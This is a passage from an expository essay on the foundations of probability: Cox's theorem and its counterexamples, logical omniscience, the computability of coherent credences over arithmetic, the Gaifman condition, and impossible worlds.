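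### From common sense to the rules of probability

Write A|X for the plausibility of A given that X is true. Cox's postulates come to this:

- A|X is a real number, and a more plausible statement gets a larger one.
- The plausibility of not-A depends only on that of A: there is a fixed function S such that (not-A)|X = S(A|X).
- There is a fixed function F such that (A and B)|X = F(A|(B and X), B|X).
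- Logically equivalent statements have the same plausibility.

The postulate about "and" uses the plausibility of A given B because the separate plausibilities of A and B don't determine the plausibility of "A and B". Hosni and Landes (2023) prove this in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* using a single toss of a fair coin. Heads and tails are equally plausible, so a function of the separate values would have to give "heads and heads" the same plausibility as "heads and tails". But "heads and heads" is just heads, which has probability one half, while "heads and tails" is impossible.

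To get the product rule, consider "A and B and C" given X. Let z be the plausibility of C, y that of B given C, and x that of A given both B and C. If we join A and B first and then add C, the result is F(F(x, y), z). If we join B and C first, it is F(x, F(y, z)). The grouping makes no difference to what the sentence means, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Multiplication satisfies this equation. Addition does too, but a reasoner who adds is only multiplying on a logarithmic scale. Cox proved that every F that satisfies the equation and is smooth enough is multiplication on some scale. After rescaling, then,

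P(A and B|X) = P(A|B and X) × P(B|X).

The rule for "not" comes from two more equivalences. Since not-not-A is equivalent to A, S(S(x)) = x. Now suppose that A implies B, and that their plausibilities are x and y. We can work out "B and not-A" by starting from B or by starting from not-A, and the two answers have to agree:

y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

If S(x) = 1 − x, both sides equal y − x. The other solutions have the form S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m) for some positive m. Raising every plausibility to the power m turns S into 1 − x and preserves the product rule. For example, someone who reports the square root of each probability gives heads about 0.71 and two heads in a row 0.5. These numbers follow the product rule but have a different rule for "not", and squaring them gives ordinary probabilities. Finally, "A or B" is equivalent to "not both not-A and not-B", so the rules for "and" and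 "not" together yield the addition rule.

### A counterexample with twelve states

The argument about grouping shows that the equation for F holds for any x, y and z that occur together as the plausibilities of three such statements, but Cox's proof requires it to hold for all values. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011, first published in 1999) shows that this difference matters.

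Halpern divides twelve states into four groups of three and gives each state a weight. An agent's belief in one set of states given another is a ratio of weights, as in ordinary probability, except that when the evidence rules out none of the three states in the last group, the agent shifts a tiny weight δ from the first of those states to the second. The table gives the relative weights within each group and the relevant beliefs.

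| Weights in the group | First state, given the first two | First two, given all three | First state, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must map the two middle numbers to the one on the right. Combining 3/5 with 5/11 gives 3/11, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19. But combining 5/11 with 11/19 first gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19. The two results differ, so no F that fits the agent's beliefs can satisfy the equation, and therefore no change of scale turns those beliefs into probabilities.

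The agent still meets the postulates. Its beliefs in a statement and in the negation add to 1, and Halpern constructs an F that is infinitely differentiable and increasing. The conflict does not arise because no three nested statements about the twelve states have the plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in succession. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the departure from probability may be far too small to notice. Halpern conjectures that every system satisfying Cox's assumptions is close, in some sense, to a probability distribution.

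### What the density assumption asks of an agent

Jeff Paris had already proved the theorem rigorously in 1994, with an extra assumption that rules out such cases. The assumption is that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, the agent has nested statements whose successive plausibilities are arbitrarily close to those numbers. The equation for F then holds at a dense set of points and, because F is continuous, everywhere.

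No agent with finitely many statements can satisfy the density assumption. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that a theorem with this assumption does not cover a roll of two dice, which has only 36 outcomes. The assumption also requires infinitely many grades of belief. Jaynes argued that plausibilities should be real numbers because a robot must store them physically, for instance as voltages or binary codes. But a 64-bit code has at most 2⁶⁴ values, so a machine that stores every plausibility in 64 bits violates the assumption.

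We can drop density if we instead assume that the equation holds for all numbers. Paul Snow pointed out that Cox did this at one point in his 1946 paper. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern agrees that he did, but thinks the assumption makes the theorem less persuasive. Any smooth F that satisfies the equation for all numbers is multiplication on some scale, regardless of what anyone believes, so the assumption alone gives most of the product rule. The proof also needs the equations for "not" to hold for all numbers, and Halpern finds it hard to see the longer one as a natural requirement on belief.

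His more attractive repairs enlarge the set of questions the agent considers. The agent can add an endless supply of fair coin tosses to its original questions, or use the same F and S for every problem it might face. An agent uncertain about the digits of pi can consider these extra questions as easily as any other agent, so logical uncertainty raises no special difficulty here. Both repairs still exclude an agent with only finitely many grades of belief, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely".

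Terenin and Draper replace density with the requirement that the rules still work when we imagine the same situation repeated independently. Two rounds of repetition turn Halpern's twelve states into four separate copies, which is enough to bring 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 into one chain and expose the conflict. The requirement is natural for dice but stranger for the googolth digit of pi, which cannot come out differently on a second try. The bettor would have to imagine an unrelated question with the same plausibilities. *The Cox Theorem* instead assigns values to unknown quantities as well as to statements, and claims that this removes the gaps Halpern used.

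Halpern did not think his counterexample was a reason to abandon probability, which has other justifications.

### Van Horn's uniqueness theorem

A different kind of repair drops F and S altogether. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, does not even assume that plausibilities are numbers. The theorem covers propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and has four requirements:

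- Replacing X by an equivalent premise, or A by a statement equivalent to it given X, leaves A|X unchanged.
- Introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation changes nothing for statements that do not contain it.
- Adding a consistent premise about an unrelated subject changes nothing.
- If X guarantees that A implies B, but not that B implies A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

From these, Van Horn proves that plausibilities correspond exactly to the fractions from 0 to 1. The plausibility A|X corresponds to the number of truth-table rows in which A and X are both true, divided by the number in which X is true. If X is just the statement that exactly one of a die's six outcomes occurs, each outcome gets 1/6.

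The proof labels the rows in which X is true from 1 to n, starting with the m rows in which A is also true. By the requirements on equivalence and new symbols, A|X must equal the plausibility of "one of the first m labels is correct", given that exactly one of the n labels is, so A|X can depend only on m and n. Adding an unrelated question with k equally detailed answers multiplies both numbers by k but must leave A|X unchanged, so A|X depends only on the ratio m/n. The last requirement ensures that different ratios give different plausibilities.

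This avoids Halpern's example, which Van Horn thinks depends on using a separate plausibility function for each problem. It does not help an agent with finitely many grades of plausibility, because a chain of statements, each implying the next but not the reverse, needs a different plausibility for each statement, and such chains can be arbitrarily long.

The theorem also makes learning depend on the premise X. If X contains no information about how a thousand statements are related, all combinations of their truth values count equally, and someone who learns that the first 999 are true must still give the last one a probability of 1/2. Carnap rejected this way of counting because it would stop people from learning from experience. Van Horn replies that the premise should include whatever links the cases, such as an unknown frequency that applies to all of them. This restores learning, but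 it moves much of what a Bayesian would put into the prior into the premise.

### Which logic does the theorem extend?

The philosopher Mark Colyvan objected that Cox's theorem assumes classical logic. According to Terenin and Draper, his point is that the theorem relies on the law of excluded middle, "A or not-A", and can fail for reasoners whose logic lacks it. For example, the equation S(S(x)) = x in the derivation relies on the equivalence of not-not-A and A, which does not hold in general in intuitionistic logic.

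Jaynes and Van Horn both state the assumption openly. Jaynes lets the robot consider only statements that are definitely true or false, and Van Horn sets out to extend only classical logic. But the objection still counts against the claim that any reasonable treatment of uncertainty must be ordinary probability. Betting arguments depend less on classical logic. Hosni and Landes describe a result of Paris's that extends de Finetti's argument to many non-classical logics. In those logics, the credences that avoid a sure loss are still weighted averages of truth values, but they may not obey the classical axioms.

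In mathematics the objection matters most for statements that no calculation is sure to settle. For example, an intuitionist will not assert that Gödel's claim about runs of zeros in pi is true or false without a proof one way or the other. The objection does not help the bettor with the pi ticket, because a calculation would settle the digit in either logic.

### Equivalence brings omniscience with it

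The postulate of Cox's theorem that matters most for logical uncertainty is that logically equivalent propositions must be equally plausible, though it attracts the least attention. Peirce's law is equivalent to "p or not-p", so a student who is certain of "p or not-p" must be just as certain of Peirce's law, even if she hasn't filled in its truth table. The same holds for every logical truth, however long its proof. Cox's theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that a rational agent must be logically omniscient.

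Many versions of the theorem build into their notation the assumption that logically equivalent sentences are equally plausible. Paris, Halpern, and Terenin and Draper attach plausibilities to sets of states rather than to sentences. Two equivalent sentences describe the same set, so the agent cannot give them different plausibilities.

Jaynes noticed that equivalences can be hard to find. He writes that we may learn that two statements have the same truth value "only after immense mathematical labor", and that the labor makes no difference to logic once someone has established the equivalence. He then says that the most primitive axiom of plausible reasoning is that statements with the same truth value are equally plausible. Read literally, this is far too strong. If Beethoven and Berlioz never met, the statement that they never met has the same truth value as "2 + 2 = 4", so the robot would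 have to be certain of it, even though Jaynes himself uses it as an example of a statement the robot may be unsure about. The axiom makes sense only for statements that somebody has shown to be equivalent, or that are equivalent as a matter of logic. On the first reading, a bettor may remain unsure about the digit until the calculation is finished, but Cox's theorem as usually stated uses the second.

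Under Van Horn's theorem, a reasoner who knows how to calculate a digit of pi cannot remain uncertain about it. Let the premise X be only that the sixth decimal of pi is exactly one of the digits 0 to 9. Then "the sixth decimal is 7" has plausibility 1/10, the value MIRI recommends for the googolth digit. But a finite calculation is a network of "and", "or" and "not" operations, so we can write it in propositional logic and add it to X. The digit is then 2 in every remaining row of the truth table, and the plausibility of 7 drops to 0. The reasoner must include the calculation, because Van Horn requires the premise to contain all relevant information and Jaynes forbids his robot to ignore any.

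Van Horn suggests thinking of the plausibility function as a program that takes two formulas and returns a value. For formulas with 100 propositional letters, a program that went through the truth table would have to check about 10³⁰ rows. Even deciding whether the value is greater than 0 requires solving a SAT problem like those MacFie's sellers had to price.

### What remains for an agent who has not seen every equivalence?

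One response is to require equal plausibility only for statements that the agent has recognised as equivalent. This initially seems promising because Cox's derivation uses only simple equivalences, such as regrouping an "and" or cancelling a double negation, which anyone who understands the words can see are true.

Unfortunately, an agent that respects every instance of such simple patterns is again logically omniscient, as with Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. Jaynes lists a handful of identities like these and notes that applying them repeatedly yields highly non-trivial relations. Together with the rules for tautologies and contradictions, they generate every equivalence in propositional logic. If the plausibility stays the same at each step, the first and last sentences of a long chain are equally plausible to the agent, even if it has never followed the steps.

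The restriction therefore has to apply to particular pairs of sentences that the agent has compared. At any time there are only finitely many of these, so the equation for F has to hold at only finitely many points, which leaves room for a counterexample like Halpern's. We could close the gaps by assuming that the equations for F and S hold for all numbers, though Halpern found this assumption hard to justify. The agent would then have to use the product rule and the rule for "not", on a suitable scale, wherever it recognised that they applied. A bettor could satisfy this with a credence of 0.5 in "odd" and 0.5 in "not odd", and pay $5 for the pi ticket.

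The restriction is a bigger problem for Van Horn's proof, because the proof's central step replaces a sentence with a list of all the truth-table rows in which it is true. An agent who recognises that the two are equivalent has completed the truth table, and so is no longer uncertain whether the sentence is a logical truth.

The theorems of Paris, Halpern, Terenin and Draper, and Van Horn don't cover an agent who recognises only some equivalences. A theorem that did would also have to deal with contradictory premises. Under the product rule, the plausibility of "the digit is odd and the coin shows heads" depends on how plausible heads is given that the digit is odd. If the digit is even, that premise contradicts arithmetic. Jaynes leaves plausibilities undefined when the premises are contradictory, because no answer could be correct. Van Horn also excludes such premises, or by convention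 gives every statement probability 1 under them. As with the argument about the $1 billion, the bettor can't apply either rule without knowing which parity is impossible. He can still see that the coin has nothing to do with pi, and that heads should get 0.5 whichever parity he supposes.

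## Can a computer hold coherent probabilities over statements of arithmetic?

Jaynes imagined his rules of plausible reasoning as the program of a robot. Carnap's inductive logic tried to use probability to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly described such a logic as a design for a "learning machine", a computer that finds regularities in data and extends them to new cases. According to Mercier and colleagues, Putnam set two conditions for such a logic in papers going back to 1956. Its language must be rich enough to express the hypotheses of science, and its probabilities must be accessible, so that someone can reason with them.

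Scientists count and calculate, so a rich language has to include arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues proved in June 2026 that no computable function is coherent over all the sentences of arithmetic. This goes beyond the earlier objections to coherence, which were about how much computation it requires. With enough time, a computer could work out the googolth digit of pi, but it could never assign coherent credences to the whole of arithmetic.

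Much of the mathematics comes from Gaifman's 1964 extension of probability to first-order logic. In 1982 he and Snir applied it to a language that combines arithmetic with terms for describing the world. Their probability functions give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, including those that nobody can prove. Mercier and colleagues start from a weaker requirement, coherence relative to Peano arithmetic (PA), which requires an agent to be certain only of what PA proves.

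### Why no program can compute them

A credence might be a number like 1/√2, whose decimal digits no computer can print in full. We therefore call a credence function computable if some program, given any sentence and any whole number n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of that sentence's credence. The program may use any amount of time and memory, as long as it finishes.

Suppose such a program existed for a function P that is coherent relative to PA. We could then use it to go through all the sentences of arithmetic one by one, accepting either the sentence or its negation, while making sure that everything accepted so far has a joint probability above 0. Let C be the conjunction of the sentences accepted so far, and let A be the next sentence on the list. By the addition rule,

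P(C and A) + P(C and not-A) = P(C).

Since P(C) is above 0, at least one of the two terms on the left is too. We can't always tell whether a given term is 0, because a tiny probability looks the same as 0 at any fixed precision. But we can compute both terms more and more precisely until one of them is definitely positive, for instance when its estimate is 0.003 with an error of at most 0.001. This search always ends, and we then accept A or not-A, whichever we found to have positive probability, and move on to the next sentence.

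The accepted sentences never contradict PA. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and the conjunction of those sentences would then have probability 0. The procedure therefore computes a completion of PA, which is a consistent set of sentences that extends PA and contains each sentence or its negation.

However, no program can compute a completion of PA. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and we can prove it with a program that does the opposite of what the completion predicts. Suppose some program computes a completion T. Write another program, K, that checks whether T contains the sentence "K prints 0". If it does, K prints 1, and otherwise K prints 0. (Computability theory has a standard way to let a program refer to its own text.)

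- If K prints 0, then PA proves that it does, because PA can reproduce any finite calculation. T therefore contains "K prints 0", but in that case K should have printed 1.
- If K prints 1, then T contains "K prints 0" although PA proves that K prints 1. T is therefore inconsistent.

Both cases are impossible, so T is not computable, and neither is P.

We can also aim K directly at an agent's credences. Let K compute the agent's credence in "K prints 0" to within 0.1, and print 1 if the result is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If K prints 0, the agent has a credence of at most 0.6 in a sentence that PA proves. If K prints 1, the agent has a credence of at least 0.4 in a sentence that PA refutes. (K is a close relative of the probabilistic liar, a sentence about its own probability.)

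This shows that the problem also arises for sentences that PA can decide. Computing K's output takes only slightly longer than computing the credence. The agent could find the answer by running K, but only after settling on a credence.

### Ways around the proof

Mercier and colleagues also rule out a program that gives only lower bounds on each credence and improves them over time. In a coherent function the credences in A and not-A add up to 1, so a lower bound for not-A gives an upper bound for A. A program that produced ever better lower bounds for every sentence would therefore produce ever better upper bounds too, and the function would be computable after all.

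Choosing a weaker theory than PA doesn't help either. K needs only enough arithmetic to reproduce a calculation, and R, the short list of axioms from the discussion of pi, is enough. A computable function can be coherent relative to pure logic. For example, in a structure with only one number, so that 0 = 1, every sentence is easy to check, and we can give probability 1 to the true ones and 0 to the rest. But any computable function that is coherent relative to pure logic gives probability 0 to R, which means that a computer using it is certain that at least one of these basic axioms of arithmetic is false. If the function gave R any positive probability, we could start the procedure above with R as the first accepted sentence and compute a completion of R, which K rules out.

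A real agent considers only finitely many sentences, and for any finite list, a table of coherent credences exists. A program could contain that table, but somebody else would then have done the reasoning, as with MacFie's rule that has the right answer written in beforehand. If we want one program that produces a suitable table for any list we give it, K can look itself up in the table and the contradiction returns.

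Even with unlimited time and memory, a reasoner that must always finish its calculation before it answers can't be coherent, so removing those limits isn't enough to make coherence an achievable ideal.

### Credences that a program approaches in the limit

A program can hold coherent probabilities if it is allowed to revise them. Mercier and colleagues use a construction that the logician Solomon Feferman studied in 1960. It goes through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. The result is a completion of PA.

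No program can carry out these instructions directly, because it would have to establish that no refutation exists. But a program can accept a sentence provisionally, search for a refutation, and switch to the negation if it finds one. Whenever it switches, it also has to reconsider all the later sentences. Its verdict on the first sentence changes at most once. After that, its verdict on the second can change at most once more, and so on. Every verdict eventually stops changing, but there is no general way to tell when this has happened. Functions that can be computed in this way are called limit-computable.

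Giving 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the others yields a coherent function, but an agent that starts with it can't learn by conditioning, because it is already certain about everything. Mercier and colleagues therefore take a weighted average of several completions that begin with different assumptions about the world. For example, one completion might begin with "the first raven is black" and get a weight of 0.6, while another begins with "the first raven is not black" and gets 0.4. Observing the raven then changes the agent's credences. The conditional probabilities are also limit-computable, since each is a ratio of two limit-computable numbers.

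Mercier and colleagues don't think this satisfies Putnam's condition of accessibility. A program might report 0.9 for a year and then settle on 0.1, and we can never tell from its current guess how far away the final value is, or even in which direction. "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile", they write. They accept that statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples. But statisticians usually know how fast their estimates converge, and they distrust an estimate that converges too slowly.

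No construction can provide such a rate. If a program could calculate how long to wait for a given precision, it could wait that long and then output the answer, which would make the function computable.

This is a strong objection to using the current guess as an estimate of the limit. It is weaker if the guesses are reasonable in their own right, given the proofs found so far. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues designed a kind of reasoner called a logical inductor. Its credences also have a coherent limit, but the designers were mainly interested in how the credences behave at finite times.

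### Demski's random theories

An earlier limit-computable function spreads probability over many more theories. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski imagines building a theory by drawing sentences at random forever, discarding any that contradict those already drawn. The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that it eventually enters the theory.

This makes the probabilities coherent. A provable sentence can never contradict the earlier ones, so it is never discarded and is certain to be added to the theory eventually. A refutable sentence is never added. For any other sentence A, either A or not-A is eventually added, but never both, so their probabilities sum to 1. To represent an agent who accepts PA, we can start with the axioms of PA already in the theory.

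Short sentences are more likely to be drawn early, before anything can exclude them. In Demski's version, a simple random grammar assembles each sentence from its parts. In Jeremy Hahn's restatement, the chance of drawing a sentence is proportional to 2^(−length), so each extra symbol halves it.

A program can't check that a theory is consistent, so Demski approximates the prior by repeated trials. To estimate the probability of A, the program draws random sentences until either A or not-A appears, then adds one to that sentence's count. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction, for one unit of time in the first trial, two in the second, and so on. If it finds one, it removes the last sentence and draws again. The estimate is A's share of the two counts, which both start at 1, so it begins at 1/2. Some early trials may include inconsistent theories, but any contradiction can be found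 in finite time. As the searches get longer, consistent theories come to dominate the counts, and the estimate converges to the prior probability.

In an example Demski takes from Gaifman, the seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne wrongly believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. Together with his beliefs about multiplication, this implied that 0 = 1. Demski's program would make the same mistake in its early trials, since it would keep theories in which the number is prime until it had time to find the contradiction. Demski considers this an advantage of the method. The program treats a theorem whose proof is too long to find like any other open question, and its estimate depends on how well the theorem fits the connections found so far.

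*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version, developed with Fallenstein, that draws random programs that print sentences instead of drawing the sentences directly. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version doesn't predict observations as well as Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, though its author calls the argument a proof sketch with a hole at the end.

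### What may a coherent agent believe about every number?

Coherence imposes surprisingly few constraints on general statements. One such statement is that PA is consistent. We can code every proof in PA as a number, so this statement means that for every number n, n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1.

If PA is consistent, then for any particular number n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. The proof consists of decoding n and checking it line by line. A coherent agent therefore gives probability 1 to every such statement and to the conjunction of any finite number of them.

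But PA doesn't prove the general statement. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states it, says that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. (This holds only for consistent theories, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.) PA doesn't refute the statement either, because the statement and all of PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers. So some completions of PA contain "PA is consistent" and others contain "PA is inconsistent". An agent that gives a weight of 1/2 to one completion of each kind is coherent and has a credence of 1/2 in the consistency of PA. With other weights, a coherent agent's credence could be 0.01.

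One can accept every instance and consistently deny the general statement because first-order axioms can't exclude structures that contain additional elements after 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers. In a structure where "PA is inconsistent" is true, one of these additional elements counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) gives a simpler example, in a language that has a name for 0 and for "the next number" but not for addition or multiplication. The example is a structure in which the ordinary numbers are followed by a second chain of elements, with no beginning and no end. Everything in the structure has a property B except one element of the second chain. "0 has B", "1 has B" and so on are therefore all true, but "everything has B" is false. An agent certain that this structure is the actual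 one gives probability 1 to each of those instances and 0 to the general statement.

The Gaifman condition rules out such credences. It says that

P(every number has property A) = lim P(0 has A, and 1 has A, and … and n has A),

where the limit is taken as n grows. For the consistency of PA, every term on the right is 1, so the general statement also gets probability 1.

### Countable additivity is not enough

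Every coherent function on sentences already corresponds to a measure on completions that is countably additive, meaning that it obeys Kolmogorov's addition rule for infinite sequences of events. The dispute over the Gaifman condition is therefore not about countable additivity, though the two look similar. Because of that similarity, we might expect the philosophers who reject countable additivity on the ground that experience is always finite to reject the Gaifman condition for the same reason.

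For coherent probabilities, countable additivity follows from the compactness theorem of first-order logic: if an infinite set of sentences is inconsistent, some finite part of it is already inconsistent. Suppose each sentence in an infinite sequence implies the one before it. We have to show that if no completion of PA contains every sentence in the sequence, then their probabilities fall to 0. By compactness, one of the sentences must be inconsistent with PA, so its probability and those of all later sentences are exactly 0. A standard extension theorem then gives a countably additive probability measure on sets of completions.

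For the consistency of PA, countable additivity implies that the completions containing every instance have a total probability of 1. This holds for any coherent function, because all completions contain every instance. The Gaifman condition adds that the completions that also deny the general statement have a total probability of 0. Hutter and colleagues prove more generally that a function satisfies the condition exactly when it gives no weight to structures in which a general statement is false but has no counterexample with a name in the language.

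(Josiah Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), even uses computability to defend countable additivity. He proves that for a large class of spaces no merely finitely additive probability is computable, and concludes that bounded agents ought to be countably additive.)

### How the Gaifman condition turns probability into truth

The Gaifman condition has strong intuitive appeal because the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "every number has A" means that each of these has A. Mercier and colleagues point out that, for swans observed one after another, "all swans are white" similarly means that the first is white, the second is white, and so on. They also prove that the Gaifman condition follows from the addition rule and certainty about what is true in all structures under consideration, if each of these structures contains only the named objects.

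In pure arithmetic, however, the condition determines the probability of every sentence. The table shows how this works for increasingly complex sentences.

| Kind of statement | Example | Why its probability is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A finite calculation | The sixth decimal of pi is 2 | PA proves or refutes it |
| Every number passes a finite check | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | If all instances are true, every finite conjunction has probability 1, and so does the limit. After a counterexample, the conjunctions all have probability 0 |
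| For every number there is another that passes a finite check | Above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2 | Each instance says that some number passes a check, so by the previous steps it already has probability 0 or 1. The limit does too |

We can repeat this for any number of alternations between "every" and "some". Each time, true sentences get probability 1 and false ones get 0. There is therefore only one function that is coherent relative to PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, and it is simply the list of arithmetical truths. (The addition axiom in this theorem of Mercier and colleagues has a product where their proof requires a sum.)

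Such a function is far from limit-computable. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic, however complicated, picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could use it to write a sentence that is true exactly when the formula doesn't pick it out. Every limit-computable function has a definition in arithmetic, so the list of arithmetical truths isn't limit-computable.

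Gaifman and Snir were aware of this. They were mainly interested in empirical statements, and proved that their functions are determined by the probabilities of empirical sentences without "every" or "some", such as "the fifth toss lands heads and the ninth does not". They proposed calling a function definable if its values on these simple sentences are definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this abandons Putnam's demand for a rich language. The simple sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the names of the numbers, and Tarski's theorem still prevents anyone from defining the function on the rest of the language.

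We could instead limit how many times "every" and "some" may alternate in a statement, since arithmetic can define truth for any fixed number of alternations. But to get a computable function, we would have to keep only statements that a finite calculation can settle, which Mercier and colleagues call a "draconian restriction". This restriction wouldn't help Savage's bettor either, since the language would still include the statement about the googolth digit.

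The Gaifman condition correctly describes what it takes for a general statement to be true, but this doesn't make it a reasonable constraint on someone who is still uncertain. A completion that contains "PA is inconsistent" is wrong about the ordinary numbers, assuming that PA is consistent, so someone who understands "every number" seems to have a reason to give it no weight. But this argument would also require them to know whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, which nobody can learn just by understanding the words. A person may know that the numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on without having worked out which completions are wrong about them, just as Pettigrew's logic student understood truth tables before she had excluded the worlds in which Peirce's law is false.

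### Learning general laws from their instances

There is another reason to want the Gaifman condition, which is that without it an agent may be unable to learn general laws. The standard example is a series of ravens, all of them black. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.1 to "all ravens are black", and 0.9 to the hypothesis that each raven's colour is like the toss of a fair coin. After n black ravens, its credence in the general law is

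0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ).

This is about 0.99 after ten ravens, and it approaches 1.

Suppose the agent moves half of the 0.1 to the hypothesis that every raven with a name is black but some nameless raven isn't. This assignment violates the Gaifman condition. The new hypothesis predicts the same observations as the general law, so the agent can never tell them apart from the evidence, and its credence in the law approaches only 0.5.

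An agent also can't learn a law that it gives probability 0. Hutter and colleagues show that this happens if the agent treats the color of each raven as an independent coin toss. However many black ravens it sees, it still gives the next one a probability of 1/2 of being black and remains certain that a non-black raven exists.

There is a proof that an agent can learn every general law that is true in some suitable structure exactly when its prior satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives a probability above 0 to every sentence that is true in a suitable structure. A suitable structure is, roughly, one where every false general statement has a named counterexample. The restriction to suitable structures is necessary because the Gaifman condition requires a probability of 0 for "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", even though that sentence doesn't contradict Peano arithmetic and an open-minded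 agent might want to give it a small probability.

Hutter and colleagues then construct a prior that meets both conditions. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one suitable structure, choose a suitable structure in which each sentence is true, and give the structure for the ith sentence a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true. Every sentence on the list therefore has a positive probability, and the Gaifman condition holds because all the structures are suitable.

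No program can carry out this construction, because no program can decide which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues call the agent that would use their prior "fictitious", and leave the search for good approximations to others. Their result is valuable mainly for empirical laws such as the one about ravens, because if we condition their prior on the axioms of arithmetic, it still satisfies the Gaifman condition and so gives probability 1 to every true law of arithmetic before the agent examines any instances.

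### Becoming certain of true laws has a price

Coherent agents can't learn arithmetical laws from examples in the way they learn about ravens. PA proves each true instance that a finite calculation can check, so a coherent agent is certain of it from the start, and conditioning on it changes nothing. We can still ask how a computer's credences should change as it does more calculations. Suppose it checks more and more even numbers and finds that each is the sum of two primes. If the law is true, we would naturally want the computer's credence in it to approach 1.

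In July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a result about credences that a program computes in stages and that converge to a limit. If the limit has some plausible coherence properties and gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form "every number passes a certain finite check", then it gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true statements of the form "for every number there is another that passes a certain finite check". MIRI released their technical report in December 2014.

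A program like K shows why, assuming the limit is fully coherent. Let H be the sentence "program L halts on every input". Given an input n, L computes the agent's credence in H at stage n, then at stage n + 1, and so on, and halts as soon as it finds a credence below 1/100.

Suppose H were false. Then L would run forever on some input n, so the agent's credence in H would be at least 1/100 at every stage from n onwards. But "L runs forever on input n" would be a true statement of the first form, because it means that L has not halted after any number of steps. By assumption, the agent's credence in this statement approaches 1. Since the statement implies that H is false, the credence in H must approach 0, which contradicts the lower bound of 1/100.

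So H is true, and L halts on every input. However long we wait, the agent's credence in H will be below 1/100 at some later stage, so its limit is at most 1/100. We could have used one in a million instead, and H would be only slightly longer.

The length matters because any coherent agent gives low probabilities to some very long true statements, since they make so many uncertain claims at once. But H makes only one claim, about a program not much longer than the one that computes the agent's credences. H is true, and in the limit the agent is at least 99% sure that it is false.

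Sawin and Demski's theorem doesn't apply to the prior that Demski had proposed a year earlier, because that prior's probabilities for true laws don't all converge to 1. If we start with the axioms of PA, there is some chance that the first sentence drawn is "PA is inconsistent". This doesn't contradict PA, so it stays in the theory, and the probability that PA is consistent remains below 1 however long the program runs. Demski acknowledged that seeing arbitrarily many instances of a law doesn't bring its probability to 1. He thought this fitted the semantics of first-order logic, where a law can fail even though all its named instances hold, but called it undesirable in other cases.

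## What can the probabilities range over, if not consistent worlds?

Demski's random theories are consistent, so any that start from the axioms of PA eventually contain "91 is not prime", because 7 × 13 = 91. Any average over such theories, or over the states in Kolmogorov's Ω, therefore gives "91 is prime" a probability of 0.

Suppose a pupil is unsure whether 91 is prime. She knows that every composite number below 100 has a prime factor below 10, and she has tried 2, 3 and 5, but not 7. She has also read that 24 two-digit numbers are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and that 21 of these are prime. She doesn't know that the exceptions are 49, 77 and 91. A credence of 7/8 seems reasonable, and so does a price of $7 for a ticket that pays $8 if 91 is prime.

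If 7/8 is a weighted average of truth values, then "91 is prime" must be true in some of the possibilities being averaged. Pettigrew calls these personally possible worlds, which means only that the pupil hasn't ruled them out. We also need to know how much of logic holds in them and what her ticket pays in each.

### Impossible worlds

In 1975 Hintikka, writing about all-or-nothing belief, proposed adding impossible worlds, which look possible to a limited thinker but violate the laws of logic. Skipper and Bjerring apply the idea to credences in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. They define an agent's credence in A as the total probability of the worlds, possible or impossible, that the agent can't exclude and in which A is true. The pupil can then give a probability of 7/8 to worlds where 91 is prime and 1/8 to worlds where it isn't.

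She is also certain of her times tables and of simple addition, so these have to hold in all her worlds. But from them she could reason as follows:

1. 7 × 13 = 7 × 10 + 7 × 3.
2. So 7 × 13 = 70 + 21.
3. So 7 × 13 = 91.
4. So 7 divides 91.
5. So 91 is not prime.

Each step is obvious, so if obvious steps hold in all her worlds, "91 is not prime" is true in all of them, and she has to be certain of it.

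Personally possible worlds had the same problem with simple logical laws. Skipper and Bjerring call it a collapse. A world that respects every simple step also respects every long derivation, because a long derivation is a chain of simple steps. They conclude that any such requirement on worlds brings back logical omniscience, while having no requirements leaves the agent with no logical competence.

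### A weaker logic still has its own consequences

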